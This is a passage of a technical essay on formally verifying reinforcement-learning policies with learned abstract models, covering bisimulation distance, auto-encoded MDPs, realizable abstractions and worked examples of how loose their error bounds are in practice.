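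Researchers have discovered options and skills in much larger settings. Option-critic learned from Atari screens, and METRA learned to move a simulated humanoid around from camera images, but neither came with a contract for any option. The difference in size also partly reflects the choice of experiments, since much of the detailed evidence about degenerate options comes from FourRooms, which has 104 cells and is far smaller than Neary and colleagues' labyrinth.

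The designed systems are limited by the difficulty of establishing each contract over all the states inside a room and of specifying the regions. A designer can specify "within half a metre of the door" in coordinates, but has no comparably short rule for the pixels of a camera image. The number of abstract states is not a limit, since even 49 rooms need only 168.

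## Learned abstract models with error bounds, and whether a proof needs meaning

When a designer has no rule for dividing camera images into regions, a neural network can learn to sort them into groups, but people may have no names for those groups. The best defence of such a model is that a proof can be valid without names. A model checker works with states, transition probabilities and labels, and renaming "west doorway" to "state 217" doesn't change its result. On this view, a learned model is good enough for verification if someone can bound how far its predictions differ from the real system's behaviour. The lack of recognisable names would make the model harder for people to understand, but it wouldn't weaken the proof.

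### Bisimulation distance

The theory behind this defence starts from bisimilarity, an exact form of equivalence between states. Two states are bisimilar if they have the same labels and, for every action, the same probability of leading into each group of bisimilar states. When rewards matter, they must match too. Merging bisimilar states makes the model smaller without changing any probability that the specification depends on.

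Exact equivalence is too strict for learned models, because a difference between 0.500 and 0.501 is enough to break it. Researchers therefore measure how far two states are from being bisimilar. For a fixed policy and a labelling function $L$, the distance is the solution of

$$d(s_1,s_2)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } L(s_1)\neq L(s_2),\\[2pt] \gamma\,W_d\big(P(\cdot\mid s_1),\,P(\cdot\mid s_2)\big) & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

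Here $W_d$ is the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average distance that probability must move to turn one distribution into another, where $d(x,y)$ is the distance from state $x$ to state $y$. The distance $d$ appears on both sides of the equation because two states are alike only if the states that follow them are alike.

Suppose that cell $x$ leads to an unsafe state with probability 0.10 and cell $y$ with probability 0.02, and that both otherwise lead to the goal, where the run ends. The unsafe state and the goal have different labels, so they are at distance 1. Turning $x$'s distribution into $y$'s requires moving 0.08 of probability from the unsafe state to the goal, so with $\gamma=0.99$ the distance between $x$ and $y$ is $0.99\times0.08\approx0.079$. The discounted probabilities of reaching the unsafe state are 0.099 and 0.020, which differ by the same amount. In general, the difference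 between two states' discounted probabilities of reaching a labelled set is never larger than the distance between the states.

Nothing in this definition refers to what a state means, apart from its labels.

### Learning the codes

Computing the distance directly is impractical in large or continuous worlds. *Distillation of RL Policies with Formal Guarantees via Variational Abstraction* (Delgrange, Nowé and Pérez, 2021) bounds it with errors that an agent can measure while it runs. The method, called a variational MDP, starts from a policy already trained with ordinary reinforcement learning. An encoder $\phi$ turns each state into a string of bits, and a second set of networks learns the transitions between these codes. The method also trains a distilled policy, which imitates the original but takes only the codes as input.

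If the specification uses two labels, "goal" and "unsafe", the encoder copies their values into two bits of every code and learns to set only the remaining bits. States with different labels therefore never share a code. This satisfies the requirement that the abstract states agree with the labelling function, but only because someone has supplied a correct labelling function.

The quality of the model depends mainly on its transition loss $\ell_P$. For each state and action, one compares the true distribution of the next code with the model's prediction and takes the largest difference in the probability of any event. The loss is the average of this difference over the states and actions that occur under the distilled policy. Let $V(s)$ be the discounted probability of reaching an unsafe state from $s$, and $\bar V(\phi(s))$ the model's value for the same quantity. Then

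$$\mathbb{E}_s\,\big|V(s)-\bar V(\phi(s))\big|\ \le\ \frac{\gamma\,\ell_P}{1-\gamma}.$$

The fraction arises because the model can be wrong by $\ell_P$ at every step, and $\gamma+\gamma^2+\gamma^3+\dots=\gamma/(1-\gamma)$.

The agent estimates the loss from sample runs. To get within $\varepsilon$ of the measured quantity with probability at least $1-\delta$, it needs $\ln(4/\delta)/(2\varepsilon^2)$ steps. The 2021 experiments used $\varepsilon=0.01$ and $\delta=0.005$, which requires about 33,400 steps regardless of the number of states. But when $\gamma=0.99$, an error of 0.01 in the loss becomes an error of 0.99 in the bound, and reducing that to 0.01 would take about 328 million steps. The formula comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which in its basic form assumes independent samples, so a verifier should draw the steps from separate runs.

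### What the bounds amount to

Delgrange, Nowé and Pérez (2023), in *Wasserstein Auto-encoded MDPs*, replaced the training objective with one that contains the transition loss directly. They also corrected a fault in the earlier model, which predicted each bit of the next code independently. In their example, the next state is the goal half the time and unsafe half the time, but never both. Predicting the bits independently gives a 25 per cent chance of a state that is both and a 25 per cent chance of one that is neither. The new model predicts the bits one after another, each depending on those before it.

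They tested the method on five standard control tasks, such as balancing a pole and landing a spacecraft. The distilled policies matched the performance of the originals, and did so up to ten times faster than with the earlier method. A model checker then computed the discounted probability of failure, where failure means reaching an unsafe position or, in some tasks, never reaching the goal. The fourth column below applies the formula above to the reported losses, with $\gamma=0.99$, and is not in the paper.

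| Task | Codes | Transition loss | Bound on the average error | Computed failure value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 512 | 0.400 | 39.6 | 0.032 |
| MountainCar | 1,024 | 0.382 | 37.8 | 0 |
| Acrobot | 8,192 | 0.649 | 64.3 | 0.002 |
| LunarLander | 16,384 | 0.131 | 13.0 | 0.070 |
| Pendulum | 8,192 | 0.540 | 53.4 | 0.035 |

Two probabilities can't differ by more than 1, so none of these bounds gives any information. A bound of 0.01 would require a loss of about 0.0001, 1,300 times smaller than the smallest loss in the table. The 2021 experiments had losses mostly between 1/5 and 3/5. Delgrange and colleagues write that these losses bound the distance and the difference in value, but that leaves out the division by $1-\gamma$. Even a loss of 1/5 gives a bound below 1 only if $\gamma$ is less than 5/6, which means looking at most about six steps ahead.

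The models are probably more accurate than their bounds guarantee, because the measured loss, like the room planner's, counts ordinary randomness as error. In LunarLander, the average return in the real environment differed by only 0.04 from the return computed in the model. But this evidence comes from testing, which requires no theorem, and it concerns the return, not the failure probability.

The failure values are also discounted, so a 24 per cent chance of failing at step 200 counts as only about 3 per cent.

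Even with a smaller loss, the guarantee would be weakest in rarely visited states, which are often the dangerous ones, because the bound is an average over the states the policy visits. For two particular states with the same code, the 2021 paper's bound grows by a factor of $1/\xi(s_1)+1/\xi(s_2)$, where $\xi(s)$ is the share of time the agent spends in $s$. If the agent spends a tenth of its time in one state and a thousandth in the other, the factor is 1,010. With a loss of 0.0001, the bound then rises from 0.01 to about 10.

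The guarantee also covers only the distilled policy, so an engineer has to use that policy in place of the original and repeat the measurement whenever it changes. Delgrange and colleagues found distillation laborious for policies that are very sensitive to noise, including some in robot simulations.

### When the codes collapse

The earlier method suffered from posterior collapse, a form of degeneracy in which the encoder learns to ignore its input and gives every state the same code, much as a dominant option is used for every decision. In one CartPole run with ordinary sampling of past experience, the agent ended up using only two codes. To prevent this, Delgrange and colleagues added a large bonus for using many codes, phased it out during training, and replayed states with rare codes more often. They did not observe collapse with the 2023 method, which needs none of these measures.

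A low transition loss can't be used to detect collapse. Take an agent that enters an unsafe state on one step in a thousand, and suppose that all the danger lies in 1 per cent of its safe states, where the risk is one in ten. An encoder that has collapsed as far as the label bits allow uses one code for "safe" and one for "unsafe". Its model predicts a risk of 0.001 from every safe state. The loss is then

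$$0.99\times0.001+0.01\times0.099\approx0.002,$$

and the bound is about 0.2, far better than anything in the table. The bound is correct, but the model can't distinguish a state with a 10 per cent risk from one with no risk at all. The distilled policy would fail too, since it would have to choose its actions in the same way in every safe state. Delgrange and colleagues therefore select models by their performance as well as their losses, and this check is essential.

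### Realizable abstractions

Auto-encoded MDPs abstract the states but still move one primitive step at a time. *Realizable Abstractions* (Cipollone, Iocchi and Leonetti, 2025) connects abstract states to options. A mapping divides the low-level MDP into blocks, such as rooms, and a high-level model describes movement between them. Each option starts when the agent enters a block and stops as soon as the agent leaves. Abel had already studied options tied to a state abstraction in this way.

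Like the room planner's model, the high-level model records where the agent came from, in this case the previous block. Suppose the model contains an action for going from block $B$ to block $C$ after arriving from block $A$. The action is realizable if a single option can imitate it from every cell where the agent might enter $B$ from $A$. For each neighbouring block, the option's discounted probability of ending there may fall short of the model's by at most $\beta$. The reward it collects inside $B$ may fall short by at most $\alpha$, after scaling.

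In one of the paper's examples, $\gamma=0.95$, and one entry cell is 11 steps from the exit while another is 21. The discounted probabilities of reaching the exit are $0.95^{11}\approx0.57$ and $0.95^{21}\approx0.34$. If the model predicts 0.6 and the tolerance is 0.09, the first cell passes and the second fails. The designer has to lower the prediction or divide the block differently.

If every action is realizable, the combined options achieve nearly the value that the model predicts. If the model is also optimistic, meaning that for every possible option it has an action at least as good, then the options for the model's best policy are nearly optimal in the real MDP. With $N$ blocks and a discount factor $\bar\gamma$ for the high-level model, the loss is at most

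$$\frac{\alpha}{(1-\gamma)^2}+\frac{\beta N}{(1-\gamma)^2(1-\bar\gamma)}.$$

The bound doesn't depend on the size of the low-level state space, and each option can be trained separately. Bisimulation is a special case of realizable abstractions with no error, but realizable abstractions can also merge states that behave differently from step to step, such as all the cells of a room.

The formal definition multiplies the probabilities by $1-\gamma$, so the first entry cell's shortfall of 0.03 becomes about 0.0015. With three blocks, $\bar\gamma=0.95$ and no reward error, the bound is still more than 35, which is again discouraging because no return can exceed 20. A smaller $\bar\gamma$ would tighten the bound, but Cipollone and colleagues prove that an optimistic model must have $\bar\gamma=\gamma$ if any option can leave a block in one step. This is usually possible in a grid where moves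 never fail, because an agent that has just entered a room can step straight back out.

People have to supply both the mapping and the high-level model. The learning algorithm, RARL, can lower rewards that the model overestimates, but it can't change the mapping, and it assumes that the model's transitions are already realizable. It also trains each option to do well on average over its entry cells, rather than from each one, and assumes that an option stays adequate when later options change where the agent enters. This dependence on entry points is central to a safety contract, although Cipollone and colleagues call it a marginal issue. For example, Jothimurugan and colleagues' robots got stuck at the edges of regions. Cipollone and colleagues' results are theoretical, with no experiments.

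### One unsafe cell among twenty

The defence of opaque models can be tested on a small example, not taken from any of these papers. An abstract state covers 20 cells of a room, one of them unsafe. An option makes six moves within those cells. One move starts beside the unsafe cell and has a 1/9 chance of slipping into it. The other five carry no risk, so the true probability of a violation is 1/9, or about 11 per cent.

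| Treatment of the 20 cells | Violation probability in the model | Use in a proof |
|---|---|---|
| One state, labelled safe | 0% | Wrong |
| One state, labelled unsafe | 100% | Valid but useless |
| Unsafe cell split off, worst risk assumed for the other 19 | 51% | Valid but loose |
| Unsafe cell split off, average risk used for the other 19 | 10.6% | Close, but not a guarantee |
| All 20 cells kept separate | 11.1% | Exact |

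Under the second treatment, a true property can become unprovable. Suppose the agent takes another route through the region and never goes near the unsafe cell. The real risk is zero, but the model still gives a risk of 100 per cent because the agent enters a state labelled unsafe. If every route to the goal crosses the region, no policy passes the check.

Auto-encoded MDPs separate the unsafe cell automatically because its label bit differs. The model they then learn resembles the fourth treatment. It assigns each of the six moves a risk of 1/54, which gives nearly the right risk for the option as a whole, but it underestimates the risk of the first move by a factor of six when a run starts beside the unsafe cell.

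Splitting the region does not require names either. An algorithm can separate cells by label and then by risk without anyone knowing that the region is, say, the space around a stove, so the defence succeeds in this respect. However, splitting adds states, and a learned grouping that ignores the labels can require many splits.

### An option that crosses the hazard

Suppose the option starts and ends in safe cells but walks through the unsafe one on every run. The unsafe label still appears in an auto-encoded MDP, which produces a new code at every primitive step, but a model that records only end points omits the crossing. Cipollone and colleagues compare options by where they leave a block, "regardless of the specific ground paths followed", so an option that crosses the unsafe cell can be a perfect realization with $\alpha=\beta=0$.

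The remedy within their framework is to make the unsafe cell its own block. Options stop when they leave their block, so entering the cell becomes an exit that the model has to represent. In the room planner, Delgrange and colleagues instead build the condition into the objective, so a run succeeds only if it avoids every bad state.

Realizability does not guarantee safety, even when the hazard has its own block, because its condition limits only how far the discounted probability of reaching a block can fall below the model's. Suppose the model contains an action that always reaches the next room in 11 steps and never enters the hazard, so its discounted probability of arrival is $0.95^{11}\approx0.57$. A shortcut takes 5 steps, arrives 74 per cent of the time and otherwise ends in the hazard. Its discounted probability of arrival is $0.74\times0.95^5\approx0.57$, slightly higher than the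 safe route's. The model gives the hazard a probability of zero, so the shortcut's 26 per cent chance of ending there does not count as a shortfall, and the shortcut realizes the safe action perfectly.

This weakness comes from using a theorem about near-optimal reward to support a claim about safety, and has nothing to do with readable names. RARL already learns each option under constraints that set minimum exit probabilities, so a designer could add a maximum for the unsafe exit. The bounds for auto-encoded MDPs don't have this weakness because they limit errors in both directions.

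### Where a person has to understand the model

None of these papers separates the proof steps that need meaning from those that don't. The division below is an inference from their theorems' assumptions.

Computing the bound, running the model checker and chaining contracts do not require knowing what a learned code means, since these steps only compare sets and multiply probabilities. The code's bits are as arbitrary as DIAYN's skill codes, and reordering them does not change any result.

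Writing the specification does require meaning, because someone has to decide which situations in the world count as unsafe. That person has to understand the labels, but not the abstract states.

Checking the labelling function is harder. In CartPole it is an easily read test on a position and an angle, but with camera images it would probably be another neural network. If this network recognises 99 per cent of the unsafe images in a test set, the error bound doesn't cover the other 1 per cent, because it assumes the labels are correct. A policy trained to avoid states labelled unsafe may also learn to go through unsafe states that the network misses, for instance if they lie on a shortcut. All of its violations could then occur in those states, so the system could be dangerous even though the proof about the labels was valid.

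Meaning is also useful when a check fails. The model checker can then produce a counterexample, a sequence of codes that leads to an unsafe state. An engineer has to find out whether the real system can behave that way or whether the sequence exists only because the model is coarse. The variational MDP helps somewhat, because its decoder maps each code to a distribution over original states. In CartPole this distribution gives typical values for four physical quantities, but for images it might give little more than a blur. A computer could test the counterexample without anyone interpreting the codes, by starting the simulator from recorded states with the right codes and watching for a violation. That would confirm many real counterexamples. But it can't confirm that a counterexample is spurious, since a violation that never appears in simulation may only be rare, and it doesn't show an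 engineer what to repair.

After retraining, a computer can likewise measure the new loss and repeat the check without understanding either model, and the proof still holds if the result is good enough. But the check can't detect a hazard missing from the specification, such as stopping at the labyrinth's fire exit. A reviewer who can read the abstract states might notice if the new policy starts doing this, but a reviewer who sees only that code 217 has become more common probably won't. Naming planning symbols by looking at pictures gives only partial protection, because the names can suggest more than the symbols represent.

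A proof can therefore hold even when people can't interpret the abstract states, provided that the labels on those states are correct and open to inspection. But uninterpretable states make errors in the specification harder to find, and a bound on the transition loss, however tight, doesn't make up for that.

### What degeneracy costs when a bound holds

Degeneracy is a different problem, because a degenerate hierarchy can satisfy an error bound. Cipollone and colleagues prove that every MDP is a realizable abstraction of itself, with zero error. In that abstraction, each state is its own block, as with one-step options. At the other extreme, a single block can cover every state, so there are no exits to compare and the whole safety question lies inside one option.

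One-step options also make the bound looser. With $\gamma=0.99$, the formula for auto-encoded MDPs multiplies the loss per primitive step by 99. If the model instead predicted the code at the end of a ten-step option, the discount per call would be $0.99^{10}\approx0.904$ and the multiplier about 9.5. LunarLander's loss of 0.131 would then give a bound of 1.2 instead of 13, assuming that the loss per prediction stayed the same and that options stopped on entering an unsafe state. The loss would probably rise, since the end of a ten-step option is harder to predict than the next step, and 1.2 is still too large to be useful. But with a loss of 0.001 per prediction, the one-step bound would be about 0.1 and the ten-step bound about 0.01, and only the ten-step bound could support a claim that the risk is below 2 per cent.
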